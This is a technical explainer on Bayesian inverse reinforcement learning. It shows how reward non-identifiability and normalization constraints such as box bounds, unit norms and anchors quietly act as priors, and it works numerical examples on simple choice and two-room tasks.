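# Reward normalization constraints as hidden priors in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

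## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and why its rewards need a convention

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of an agent's actions to infer what the agent is trying to achieve, expressed as a reward function. A reward function gives a number to each situation the agent can be in. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that collects a high total. Engineers use the inverse method when the reward is hard to write down, as with driving in traffic or flying a helicopter. Economists have worked on the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice, for example to recover workers' preferences from the jobs they accept. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that a widely used machine-learning version and the economists' version are the same model described in different terms.

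Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the example of a four-state task in which the agent keeps returning to one state, from which it moves at random to one of three states. A high reward at any of the three would explain this behaviour. The paper therefore infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. More data, or data from another task, may distinguish between reward functions like those in the example. But other reward functions give the same probability to every possible record of behaviour in a task, so no number of demonstrations from that task can distinguish between them.

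### The expert model

The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s' | s, a) giving the probability of each next state s', a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

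The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. It obeys the Bellman equation

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V*(s')], where V*(s) = max_b Q*(s,b)

and the expectation runs over next states. Finding Q* from R means solving a planning problem. Going back from Q* to R takes one subtraction, and Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build their method on this one-to-one correspondence.

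The usual model of the expert assumes that better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b))

The rationality coefficient β says how sharply choices follow differences in value. At β = 0 the expert picks at random, and as β grows the expert comes ever closer to always taking the best action. The literature calls such an expert Boltzmann-rational, and Ramachandran and Amir write α for β. The likelihood p(D | R) of a set of demonstrations D is the product of these probabilities over the observed state-action pairs, and Bayes' rule turns a prior p(R) into a posterior:

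p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D)

In the original formulation, Ramachandran and Amir divide by a normalising constant Z, but their proof that the sampler converges quickly leaves Z out. Because Z depends on R, dropping it means that adding the same amount of reward to every state raises the likelihood, even though the optimal behaviour stays the same. Later work, including that of Bajgar and colleagues, divides by the sum over actions as above, and the results below hold for that version.

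If p(D | R) = p(D | R') for every possible set of demonstrations D, then by Bayes' rule the posterior odds between the rewards R and R' equal their prior odds, however many demonstrations are observed. Rewards that share their likelihoods in this way form an equivalence class. Demonstrations can change the total probability of a class, but the relative probabilities of the rewards within it come entirely from the prior.

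In a task with two rooms, for example, the agent stays or switches rooms at each step, and the rooms have rewards r₁ and r₂. Let d = r₂ − r₁. Whichever room is better, V* is higher in room 2 than in room 1 by d, so going to room 2 is worth γd more than going to room 1. The expert therefore goes to room 2 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βγd)), whichever room it is in now, and the likelihood depends on the two unknown rewards only through βγd.

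### Shift, potential shaping and scale

A **shift** adds a constant c to the reward of every state. In a task that never ends, this raises every Q* value by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). The resulting common factor cancels between the numerator and denominator of each choice probability, so the probabilities don't change. In the two rooms, rewards of (0, 1) and (10, 11) therefore predict the same behaviour. The proof requires every course of action to receive the constant equally often. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of these methods in travel research, accordingly limits the claim to a fixed horizon or an otherwise controlled episode length. Where actions can affect when the episode ends, a positive c favours actions that prolong it.

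**Potential shaping** adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s', where Φ is any function of states. Ng and colleagues introduced it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Along any infinite path, the discounted additions telescope to −Φ(s₀), because each later γᵗΦ(sₜ) is added once and subtracted once. So Q*(s,a) falls by Φ(s) for every action a in state s, and the change cancels just as a shift does. For example, if Φ is 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2, with γ = 0.9, entering room 2 earns an extra 0.9. Leaving one step later subtracts 1, which discounts to 0.9, so a round trip from room 1 gains nothing.

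Most of this freedom exists only if the reward can depend on the action or the next state, because the added term usually varies with the action through the next state. If rewards depend on the current state alone, a potential is admissible only when E[Φ(s') | s, a] is the same for every action in each state. In the two rooms, staying and switching lead to different places, so Φ must be equal in both, and the transformation only adds the constant (γ − 1)Φ to every reward. Kang states that, in general, state-only rewards are identifiable up to a constant exactly when the transition rule admits only constant potentials. With N states and k actions, a state-action reward has Nk numbers. Behaviour can determine N(k − 1) of these dimensions, and potential shaping leaves the other N undetermined. A state-only reward has N numbers, and in many tasks behaviour leaves only one dimension undetermined.

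**Scale.** Multiplying all rewards by a positive k multiplies every Q* value by k, so the exponent βQ* becomes βkQ*. Multiplying β by k instead would have the same effect. If β is known, enough demonstrations will therefore reveal the change in rewards. For example, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the expert in the two-room task goes to room 2 with probability 0.71 when d = 1 and 0.86 when d = 2.

Behaviour does not reveal the scale of the reward in two situations. The first is when β is unknown, because (R, β) and (kR, β/k) predict the same behaviour. Strictly, this ambiguity belongs to the pair. If an analyst puts an ordinary proper prior on β and averages over it, the likelihood for R does change with k, because the prior on β has implicitly set the units. The second is when the expert is perfectly optimal, because its choices depend only on which action is best. For such an expert, Amin and Singh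 (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that R and kR + c have the same optimal policies in every environment and that, for state-only rewards, no other pairs do. They treat the ambiguity as a matter of units and represent each class of equivalent rewards by the one whose smallest value is 0 and largest is 1.

If we assume the expert is perfectly optimal, a constant reward fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal. Under the Boltzmann model, a constant reward predicts that the expert chooses uniformly at random, so a consistent expert's choices soon become unlikely under that reward. The frequency of the expert's mistakes also shows how much better one action is than another, whereas a flawless expert's choices show only which is better.

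### Is the list complete?

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove that the policy of a Boltzmann-rational expert with known β determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution rearranges rewards among the possible next states of an action while keeping their expected value fixed. It disappears when rewards depend only on the state, or only on the state and action. Their result doesn't include rescaling the reward, because they take β as given. It does include adding a constant to the reward, which is potential shaping with a constant potential. However, they require potentials to be zero at terminal states, which rules out a non-zero constant potential wherever an episode can end.

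The core of the proof is that choice probabilities determine how far each action's value falls below that of the best action, since Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = (1/β) log[P(a | s) / max_b P(b | s)]. If two rewards R and R' produce the same probabilities, their Q* values differ only by a function of the state, Φ(s) = V*(s) − V'*(s). Substituting Q* − Φ into the Bellman equation and solving for the reward gives R' = R − Φ(s) + γE[Φ(s')], which is potential shaping in expectation.

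The same characterisation holds for the related maximum causal entropy model, in which the expert trades reward against the randomness of its own policy and accounts for that randomness when planning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, had already worked out this case for rewards on states and actions, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite tasks to very general state and action spaces. The classes are much larger for a perfectly optimal expert. Skalse and colleagues show that each class then contains every reward with the same set of best actions in each state.

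All of these results assume a fixed task and unlimited data from an expert who fits the assumed model. Demonstrations that never reach part of the state space do not determine the rewards there. But Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations of one reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover it up to a constant, because a potential that cancels in one setting generally does not cancel in the other. Real people are also not Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the standard expert models are simple forms of noisy optimality and will be wrong in practice. An equivalence class therefore depends on the assumed model of the expert.

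### Why a flat prior over all rewards fails

An analyst with no opinion about the rewards might try a flat prior, p(R) = 1 for every vector of rewards R. Ramachandran and Amir suggest it for anyone unwilling to set a largest possible reward. This prior has an infinite integral. Bayesian statistics allows this if the posterior has a finite integral, but here the posterior's integral is also infinite.

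The first reason is that, in a task that never ends, R and R + c have the same likelihood for every constant c. Because this likelihood is positive, its integral over all c is infinite, whatever the demonstrations were. If rewards may depend on actions, the integral is also infinite along all N dimensions of potential shaping.

Removing the shift, for example by fixing one state's reward at zero, does not always make the integral of the likelihood finite, because the likelihood does not always fall as rewards grow. Take the two rooms with r₁ = 0, β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the expert went to room 2 on seven steps out of ten, the likelihood peaks at r₂ ≈ 0.94 and falls towards zero on both sides, and the integral is finite. If the expert went there on all ten steps, the likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as r₂ increases, so the integral diverges.

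The general rule for state-only rewards and known β has the same form. With the shift removed, the flat prior gives a proper posterior exactly when no non-constant reward makes every demonstrated action optimal. If some such reward r exists, consider all rewards kr + e, where k is any positive number and e changes no state's reward by more than 1. The perturbation e moves each Q* value by at most 1/(1 − γ), so each demonstrated action stays within 2/(1 − γ) of the best one however large k becomes. The likelihood therefore stays above a fixed positive number on an infinitely long tube of rewards, and its integral is infinite. If no such reward exists, then for every r of length one the demonstrated actions have a positive total shortfall from the best actions, and by continuity the smallest such total, m, is also positive. The likelihood at kr is then at most exp(−βkm), which falls fast enough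 as k grows for the integral to be finite.

Statisticians know this pattern from regression models for choices, where perfectly separated data push the coefficients towards infinity. *Existence of the MLE and Propriety of Posteriors* (Speckman, Lee and Sun, 2009) gives the corresponding necessary and sufficient conditions for a broad family of choice models. The problem is common in inverse reinforcement learning, because a few demonstrations from a skilful expert will usually all be optimal under some reward, such as the expert's own.

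A sampler run on such a posterior may show no sign of a problem. The manual for the statistical software Stan, in *Sampling difficulties with problematic priors*, notes that Gibbs sampling, which updates one unknown at a time, can look efficient and well behaved on an improper posterior that it cannot explore. Gelfand and Sahu (1999), in *Identifiability, Improper Priors and Gibbs Sampling for Generalized Linear Models*, show that for a related class of models the output can still support inference about certain unknowns. The difference d between the two rooms, unlike the separate levels r₁ and r₂, is a natural candidate when the expert has visited both, since the likelihood alone determines it.

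### Three families of constraint

A proper prior over all rewards, such as a bell curve centred on zero, would also make the posterior finite. Many practitioners instead fix the units or the zero point with a constraint, commonly one of three kinds. A bound keeps every reward between −Rmax and Rmax, and adding a uniform prior within those limits gives the box prior that Ramachandran and Amir list first. A unit norm fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 when the reward is a weighted sum of state features. An anchor sets the reward of a chosen state, action or outcome in advance, usually at zero, as economists do when they treat the payoff of one action in each state as known.

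Kang describes the anchor action as a normalisation and not a restriction, because the model can still represent every behaviour it could before. This is reassuring for an estimator that returns a single reward. But a Bayesian analysis also assigns a weight to each equivalence class, and a constraint can change those weights while leaving every behaviour possible. In the two rooms, if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, d = 0 is represented by the segment of equal pairs from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), while d = 2 is represented only by the point (−1, 1). The effect of a constraint on the inference therefore depends on which members of each class remain and how much weight they have.

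## When fixing a representative is free and when it acts as a prior

Suppose an expert chooses between two options, A and B, ten times and picks A eight times. Each choice brings a reward and has no later consequences. With β = 1, the expert model gives A the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = R(A) − R(B) is the reward gap. The likelihood is highest when this probability equals the observed frequency of 0.8, at d = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

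All pairs of rewards with the same gap form one equivalence class. If we plot R(A) against R(B), each class is a diagonal line. We can represent each line by the pair with R(B) = 0, or by the pair whose rewards add up to zero. Both choices keep a representative for every possible gap, so neither excludes any behaviour.

### What a normalisation cannot change

Economists call a rule of this kind a normalisation and often impose it "without loss of generality". Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, works out when that phrase is justified. Gao defines a normalisation as a rule that maps all members of a class to one representative within it, and different classes to different representatives. The identified set of a quantity is the set of values that remain possible with unlimited data. Gao proves that no normalisation changes the identified set of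 any quantity. This follows in one step because a reward and its representative predict the same data, so swapping them leaves the model unchanged.

A normalisation therefore cannot supply information. Unlimited data determine the gap d whether or not the analyst sets R(B) to 0, but the expert's original R(A) could still be anything. Setting R(B) = 0 lets the analyst report a single number for R(A), but that number is just the gap.

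Percentages are especially easy to misread. Gao points out that a rise from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvins. Similarly, whether the expert values A 50% more than B depends on where the analyst put the zero.

The theorem takes the model as fixed. In a remark, Gao adds that anything an analyst introduces after normalising, such as a prior, must be well defined on classes. A restriction meets this condition if it keeps or drops whole classes, as |d| ≤ 2 does. Requiring both rewards to lie between −1 and 1 fails, because that box contains (0, 0) but not (5, 5), which is in the same class. A prior meets the condition if the probability it gives each set of classes does not depend on which representatives the analyst chooses.

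Gao's notion of equivalence is also stricter than equal likelihood, because it requires every assumption of the model to be preserved. In Gao's example, a model of friendship, people's sociability scores are independent random draws. If the first person's score is subtracted from everyone's and the threshold for friendship is adjusted to match, the model predicts the same friendships. But the new scores are no longer independent, because the same random score has been subtracted from each. Similarly, if a prior under which rewards are independent counts as part of the model, changing the zero point of the rewards no longer gives an equivalent model.

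Freyberger (2020), in *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*, defines a normalisation relative to the quantity of interest. Let Θ₀ be the set of rewards that fit unlimited data, Θ_N the set that satisfies the restriction, and g the quantity. The restriction is a normalisation with respect to g if, whatever the true reward is,

{g(R) : R in both Θ₀ and Θ_N} = {g(R) : R in Θ₀}

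Setting R(B) = 0 passes this test when g is the gap or the probability of choosing A, but fails it when g is R(A). If the analyst also requires R(A) to lie between −1 and 1, the combined restriction fails even for the gap. No permitted reward then fits an expert whose true gap is 1.39, so the set on the left is empty.

Freyberger applies the definition to models of how children's skills develop, where researchers routinely fix the scale of a skill they cannot observe directly. With one common formula for skill growth, the parameters cannot be determined without this restriction. Another formula already determines the scale, so the restriction conflicts with it, and recording a skill measure in months instead of years can then change the estimated effect of parental investment. Reward constraints can likewise be harmless in one model and substantive assumptions in another. For example, fixing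 the length of a reward vector only sets units if β is unknown, but is an assumption about the expert if β is known.

### The prior on classes

Both definitions concern what unlimited data can determine. A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior probability for each class. To find it, write each reward vector R in terms of two coordinates: u, which says which class it belongs to, and v, which gives its position within the class. The induced prior on classes is then

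p(u) = ∫ p_R(R(u,v)) |det ∂R/∂(u,v)| dv

where p_R is the prior density on rewards and the integral runs over the positions that the constraint allows. The determinant is the Jacobian of the change of coordinates. It corrects for the fact that equal steps in u and v can cover unequal volumes of reward space.

For the two options, let u be the gap d and v the reward of B. The Jacobian is 1, and the formula becomes

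p(d) = ∫ p_R(d + v, v) dv

Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, uses the same integral in a model that rates teams by their game results. The probability that one team beats another depends on the gap between their ratings exactly as the expert's choice depends on d, so Whelan treats two priors as equivalent if they give the gaps the same distribution.

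The Jacobian matters more when a class consists of all positive multiples of a reward vector. We can write a vector of N rewards as R = kw, where w has length 1 and k is positive. The Jacobian is proportional to kᴺ⁻¹, so an interval of k with fixed width covers more volume at larger k.

The likelihood depends on u alone, so the posterior factors as

p(u, v | D) ∝ p(D | u) p(u) p(v | u)

The demonstrations change only p(u), while p(v | u), the prior on positions within a class, stays fixed. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) notes that we can still learn about v indirectly from data when the range of v depends on u. In the box, for example, if the gap is close to 2, then R(A) must be close to 1 and R(B) close to −1, although the choices reveal only the gap.

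*The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that a proper posterior requires both a proper posterior on u and a proper conditional prior on v. A flat prior over all rewards makes the conditional prior on v improper.

How much the prior on v matters depends on the question. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out that the decision with the lowest expected loss in models like these can depend on that prior even with unlimited data. The paper therefore considers all the conditional priors that the restrictions allow and guards against the worst case. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) reports that, in some earlier applications, this kind of check showed that much of the apparent information in the posterior came from the conditional prior. In the paper's own study of oil supply shocks, the check changed little because the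 data and the restrictions already determined the responses closely. In the A-or-B problem, the prior on v does not affect the posterior for the gap, but for a given gap it alone determines the posterior for R(A) and R(B).

### Three effects of a constraint

A constraint can change the relative probabilities of classes without excluding any. Suppose the two rewards have independent standard normal priors. Integrating over the rewards in each class gives the difference d = R(A) − R(B) a normal prior with variance 2. If the analyst instead anchors R(B) at 0 and keeps the standard normal prior for R(A), d has variance 1. This anchor excludes no class and is a normalisation by Gao's definition, but it lowers the prior probability of a gap larger than 2 in either direction from 16% to 5%. After A is chosen eight times in ten, the posterior mean of d is 1.16 without the anchor and 0.94 with it.

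A less obvious case uses a natural representative, the logarithms of the expert's choice probabilities. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that these logarithms are themselves a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. In a single choice with β = 1, their exponentials add up to 1, and every class contains exactly one set of rewards with this property. An analyst might then put a uniform prior on the exponentials.

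Whelan derives the induced prior for three teams, calling the exponentials "strengths". A uniform density on the strengths gives all gaps between log-strengths equal weight, but not once the strengths are required to sum to 1. By Whelan's formula, one team trailing two equal teams by 3 then has about three times the density of one team leading two equal teams by 3. This imbalance comes entirely from making the prior uniform over strengths that sum to 1. Whelan objects to such priors for rating teams because reversing every result should simply reverse the ratings.

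A constraint can also exclude classes by leaving them no representative. An excluded class has zero prior probability and so, by Bayes' rule, zero posterior probability. For example, if R(B) is fixed at 0, adding the bound −1 ≤ R(A) ≤ 1 excludes every class in which R(A) and R(B) differ by more than 1.

Third, the normalization constraint determines which representative of each class the analyst averages. If the posterior mean of the gap is 1.16, an analyst who sets R(B) = 0 reports mean rewards of 1.16 and 0, while one who makes the rewards sum to zero reports 0.58 and −0.58. The reported means can differ in this way even if both analyses assign the same probabilities to the classes. The difference doesn't affect predictions of this expert's next choice between A and B, but it matters if someone compares R(A) with a reward from another study, or uses the rewards in a task where the agent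 can also decline both options for a reward of zero.

### Why a slice needs a measure

An analyst cannot avoid reweighting simply by keeping the original prior and conditioning on the constraint. A slice such as R(A) + R(B) = 0 is a line in a plane, so it has no area and its prior probability is zero. The usual definition of conditional probability would then divide zero by zero. The analyst could instead condition on a thin region around the line and let its thickness shrink to zero, but the answer depends on the shape of the region. This dependence is called the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

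Bungert and Wacker (2020), in *The lion in the attic*, illustrate how conditioning on a line depends on the thin region used to approximate it. They use two independent standard normal variables, which can stand for the rewards R(A) and R(B). Let x be the value of R(A) on the line R(A) + R(B) = 0. If the thin region contains all pairs whose sum is within ε of zero, it is a strip of constant width, and the density of x is proportional to exp(−x²) as ε goes to zero. Apart from the origin, the same line consists of the pairs whose ratio R(A)/R(B) is −1. The pairs whose ratio is within ε of −1 form a wedge that narrows towards the origin, and the limiting density is then proportional to |x| exp(−x²).

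The strip puts its highest density at x = 0, where the expert is indifferent between A and B, while the wedge puts zero density there. If the expert chooses A eight times in ten, the posterior mean of the gap is 1.16 for the strip and 1.52 for the wedge, even though the two differ only in the formula used to describe the line.

Bungert and Wacker propose measuring probability by length or area on the surface itself, weighted by the original density. This agrees with the shrinking-region method when the region has constant width. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, instead ask the analyst to declare a measure of distance as part of the model. They prove that, given that choice, the conditional distribution is unique whenever it exists. In a controlled experiment where they knew the measurement geometry, ignoring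 it could produce uncalibrated posteriors, whose stated probabilities did not match how often they were right.

Their solution is harder to apply to reward constraints. A unit norm or a zero sum is usually a convention rather than an instrument reading, so there may be no measurement process to determine the right distance. Ordinary length is a reasonable default, but it depends on the coordinates. If the analyst changes the units of one feature's weight from metres to kilometres, lengths on the slice change too. Gao's comparison of fixing a weight vector's length with fixing one of its coefficients raises a related issue, since the two rules identify the same things but give the slice different geometries.

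Calling a prior "uniform on the slice" doesn't fully specify it either, because a prior that is uniform in the slice's coordinates may not be uniform by area. Diaconis, Holmes and Shahshahani (2012), in *Sampling From A Manifold*, show this with a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Two angles specify each point, one around the ring and one around the tube. Choosing both angles uniformly puts too many points on the inner side, where equal steps in angle cover less area. In their example the ring has radius 1 and the tube has radius 0.9, so points are 19 times as dense at the innermost edge as at the outermost. Sampling uniformly by area requires a Jacobian correction.

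This ambiguity does not affect the induced prior when the analyst starts with a proper prior on all rewards and integrates over v. The integral sums the probability already present along each class, so the choice of v does not matter once the formula includes the Jacobian. The ambiguity arises only when the analyst restricts the rewards to a slice of zero volume and must decide how to spread probability over it.

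### Four constraints on the same ten choices

For eight choices of A in ten, the likelihood is

p(D | d) = exp(8d) / (1 + exp(d))¹⁰

Multiplying this by each induced prior and integrating numerically gives the results below. In the third row, the integral is a sum over two points.

| Constraint and prior on rewards | Induced prior on d | Posterior mean of d | Posterior standard deviation | Posterior probability that B is better |
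|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards uniform on [−1, 1] | Triangular on [−2, 2], peak at 0 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 5.8% |
| R(B) = 0, R(A) uniform on [−1, 1] | Uniform on [−1, 1] | 0.57 | 0.34 | 7.5% |
| Rewards sum to 0 and have unit L2 norm, both signs equally likely | Half on −1.41, half on 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.04 | 0.02% |
| Independent standard normal rewards | Normal, mean 0, variance 2 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 3.5% |

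All four analyses conclude that the expert prefers A. They differ on how strongly and with what confidence, even though they use the same demonstrations and expert model.

**Both rewards in a box.** The prior on rewards is flat, with density 1/4 everywhere in the square, but the prior on the gap is not. For a gap of d, both R(B) and R(B) + d must lie between −1 and 1, which leaves R(B) an interval of length 2 − |d|. Integrating the density over this interval gives

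p(d) = (2 − |d|) / 4

The general formula from Diaconis and colleagues, which integrates over length along each class, gives the same answer. The segment of the line inside the square has length √2(2 − |d|), and dividing by the Jacobian √2 leaves 2 − |d|.

The prior density at d = 0 is therefore more than three times the density at 1.39, because more pairs of rewards in the box have similar values. This lowers the posterior mean to 0.83. The box also excludes gaps larger than 2. With more than two states, how far the rewards can shift within the box depends in the same way on the difference between the largest and smallest reward.

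**An anchor and a bound.** The induced prior is uniform, so it does not favour small gaps over large ones within the permitted range. The posterior mean is still the lowest in the table because of the bound, not the anchor: the range stops at 1, but the likelihood peaks at 1.39. With R(B) = 0 and a flat, unbounded prior on R(A), the posterior is proper because the expert chose each option at least once. It has a mean of 1.59 and a standard deviation of 0.88, and about 74% of it lies above 1, where the bound excludes it. The bounded posterior's standard deviation is only 0.34, largely because the analyst allowed a narrow range.

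Only two pairs of rewards, (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), sum to zero and have unit norm. Their gaps are √2 and −√2. Making the rewards sum to zero is a free choice of representative. Because β is known, also fixing the norm excludes all but two classes, so it acts as a prior.

The data favour the positive gap over the negative one by a factor of exp(6√2), or about 4,800, so the standard deviation is tiny. It reflects uncertainty only about the gap's sign, because the constraint fixes its size. The posterior mean is close to the maximum likelihood estimate by coincidence. If the expert had chosen A six times in ten, the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap would be 0.41, but the posterior mean under this constraint would be 1.26.

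Independent normal priors on the rewards allow any gap and pull the estimate only mildly towards zero. The prior they induce on the gap has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41, the same as the two-point prior in the row above. But the posterior standard deviation is 0.67 with the normal priors and 0.04 with the two-point prior, so induced priors with the same mean and standard deviation can give very different posteriors.

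An analyst can also put a prior on a quantity that the data determine and work back to the parameters. Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, do this for a broad family of choice models by putting the prior on choice probabilities. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the posterior converges to the true set of compatible parameters as data accumulate. In the A-or-B problem, a uniform prior on the probability of choosing A gives a posterior mean of 1.22 for the gap and a standard deviation of 0.72. This prior is well defined on classes, as Gao requires, but it is still a choice. A prior that is flat in the gap gives a posterior mean of 1.59, as above, and either prior could be called uninformative.

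More data reduce the effect of a prior that reweights reward values, but cannot recover values that the prior excludes. If the expert chose A 800 times in 1,000, the box prior and the independent normal prior would both give a posterior mean of about 1.38. The anchor with a bound would give a posterior mean of 0.99, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, and would predict that the expert chooses A about 73% of the time.

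## Bounded reward ranges

When nothing else is known, Ramachandran and Amir treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution, which they choose to suit the task. An analyst with no opinion about the rewards can use the box prior, or the flat prior over all rewards if there is no obvious value for Rmax. They suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero if most states probably have negligible rewards, and a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range for planning tasks, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones.

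As printed, the Laplacian density integrates to 2 and the Beta density to πRmax instead of 1, which is harmless because a sampler uses only ratios of densities. But the Beta density runs from 0 to Rmax, so it rules out the negative rewards that the accompanying text mentions. It is also symmetric, so a state is as likely to have a reward near the top of the range as near the bottom, and a task with few goals needs an asymmetric version.

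For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir also try a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, and it recovers the rewards better than the uniform and Gaussian priors do. Later work mostly repeats the simpler options. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a uniform prior if only the reward range is known, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if rewards should lie near specific values. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) mentions uniform, Gaussian and Beta priors and assumes the uniform one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call a uniform prior over a box the most popular reward prior in the literature.

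### How much of each class fits in the box

Take a task that never ends, with state-only rewards that behaviour determines up to a shift. Each equivalence class is then a line of rewards R + c. The box keeps only a segment of this line. If the largest and smallest rewards differ by ρ, then c can move through an interval of length

2Rmax − ρ

and the prior density of the class is proportional to this length. For two options, this gives the triangular prior in the table above. With Rmax = 1, a class with a range of 0.9 keeps an interval of length 1.1. Doubling all its reward differences gives a class with a range of 1.8, which keeps only 0.2 and so has less than a fifth of the density. The box excludes every class with a range above 2.

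When there are many states, rewards drawn from the box prior are likely to span most of the allowed interval. For n independent uniform rewards on [−1, 1], the expected difference between the largest and smallest is 2(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two states, 1.64 for ten and 1.96 for a hundred. The probability that ten rewards all lie within 1 of each other is about 1%.

Both facts are true because far more classes have a wide range than a narrow one. A class has n − 1 independent differences, so the volume of classes with a range near ρ grows as ρⁿ⁻². Multiplying this by the length of the interval gives the prior density of the range:

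p(ρ) ∝ ρⁿ⁻² (2Rmax − ρ)

With ten states and Rmax = 1, a reward range near 1.8 is about 47 times as probable as one near 0.9, even though doubling the reward differences of any single class lowers its density.

Which effect matters more depends on the demonstrations. If they determine all the differences closely, the posterior is concentrated on similar classes, and 2Rmax − ρ hardly varies among them unless ρ is near the limit. If the rewards of most states remain uncertain, as with a few short demonstrations in a large task, the posterior on the range is almost the same as the prior.

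The prior also nearly fixes the overall spread of the rewards, and therefore the length of the reward vector once the mean is subtracted. Across 100 states, the standard deviation of the rewards is typically between 0.55 and 0.60. But the difference between the rewards of any two particular states has the same triangular prior however many states there are.

### How decisive the expert can be

Scaling all rewards has the same effect as scaling β, so the bound Rmax affects behaviour only through the product βRmax.

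This product limits how decisive the expert can be. Every V* lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), so with state-only rewards the odds of one action over another are at most

exp(2βγRmax/(1 − γ))

With β = Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is e¹⁸, a very loose limit, but the odds reach it only if one action leads permanently to the best possible reward and the other permanently to the worst. In the two rooms, the expert can reverse each choice at the next step, so the highest possible odds are e¹·⁸, or about 6 to 1. Under the model, the expert therefore goes to the better room at most 86% of the time. If the expert actually goes there on 95% of steps, a reward gap of 3.27 fits the behavior, but the posterior for the gap stays below 2 however many steps the analyst observes. Rmax would have to be at least 1.64 to allow a gap of 3.27. The cap is even tighter if Rmax shrinks in proportion to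 1/N while β stays fixed, as in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem on fast sampling.

In a task that never ends, replacing the reward range [−1, 1] with [0, 1] is equivalent to halving β. Each reward x in [−1, 1] becomes (x + 1)/2 in [0, 1]. The added constant cancels, leaving only the factor of one half. In the two-room example, the highest possible probability of choosing the better room falls from 86% to 71%.

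The replacement has another effect if the task can end. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) tests a sampler on a 3×3 grid where the expert heads for a terminal tile worth 10 and should avoid a tile worth −30. The posterior allows a mildly negative reward at the terminal tile, because the expert might be going there to escape negative rewards elsewhere. A prior on [0, 1] rules out this explanation.

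### From segments to polytopes

If rewards can depend on the action, potential shaping gives each class N dimensions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the fitting objective as flat along an affine subspace, which is the many-dimensional version of a line or plane. The box cuts a polytope out of this subspace, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. For a class containing R, the polytope consists of all potentials Φ that satisfy

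−Rmax ≤ R(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) ≤ Rmax

for every state and action. Among classes with the same best actions, the prior density is proportional to the polytope's volume.

Suppose each move in the two rooms has its own reward, with γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1. If the expert is indifferent everywhere, the permitted pairs of potentials form a thin parallelogram from (−10, −10) to (10, 10), with an area of about 21. If going to room 2 is better by 0.9 from either room, the area is about 16, so this class has just over three quarters of the weight of indifference. With state-only rewards, the same behaviour requires d = 1 and has half the weight of indifference. The box therefore reduces the weight of this preference less when rewards can depend on actions.

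Lazzati and Metelli prove that the box can give different weights to different policies. In their example with one state, two actions and β = 1, the slice has length 2 for an expert who chooses each action half the time, and 2 − log 2 (about 1.31) for an expert who chooses the first action a third of the time.

They also give an example with a perfectly optimal expert. In state 1 the expert can stay or move to state 2, where both actions lead back to state 2. This gives four deterministic policies. As γ approaches 1, the policy of staying in state 1 and taking the first action in state 2 is optimal in a sixth of the box instead of a quarter. The three rewards are independent, so the better of the two in state 2 beats the reward for staying in state 1 with probability 2/3. The analyst has therefore assigned that probability to the expert moving before seeing any demonstrations.

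Lazzati and Metelli call this a bias, but it doesn't really come from the box, because any continuous prior that draws all the rewards independently from the same distribution, such as a Gaussian, gives the same odds in this example. The odds also depend on the transition rule. Lazzati and Metelli show that if the rule is drawn uniformly at random, the box gives all deterministic policies equal weight on average, although this does not extend to Boltzmann-rational experts.

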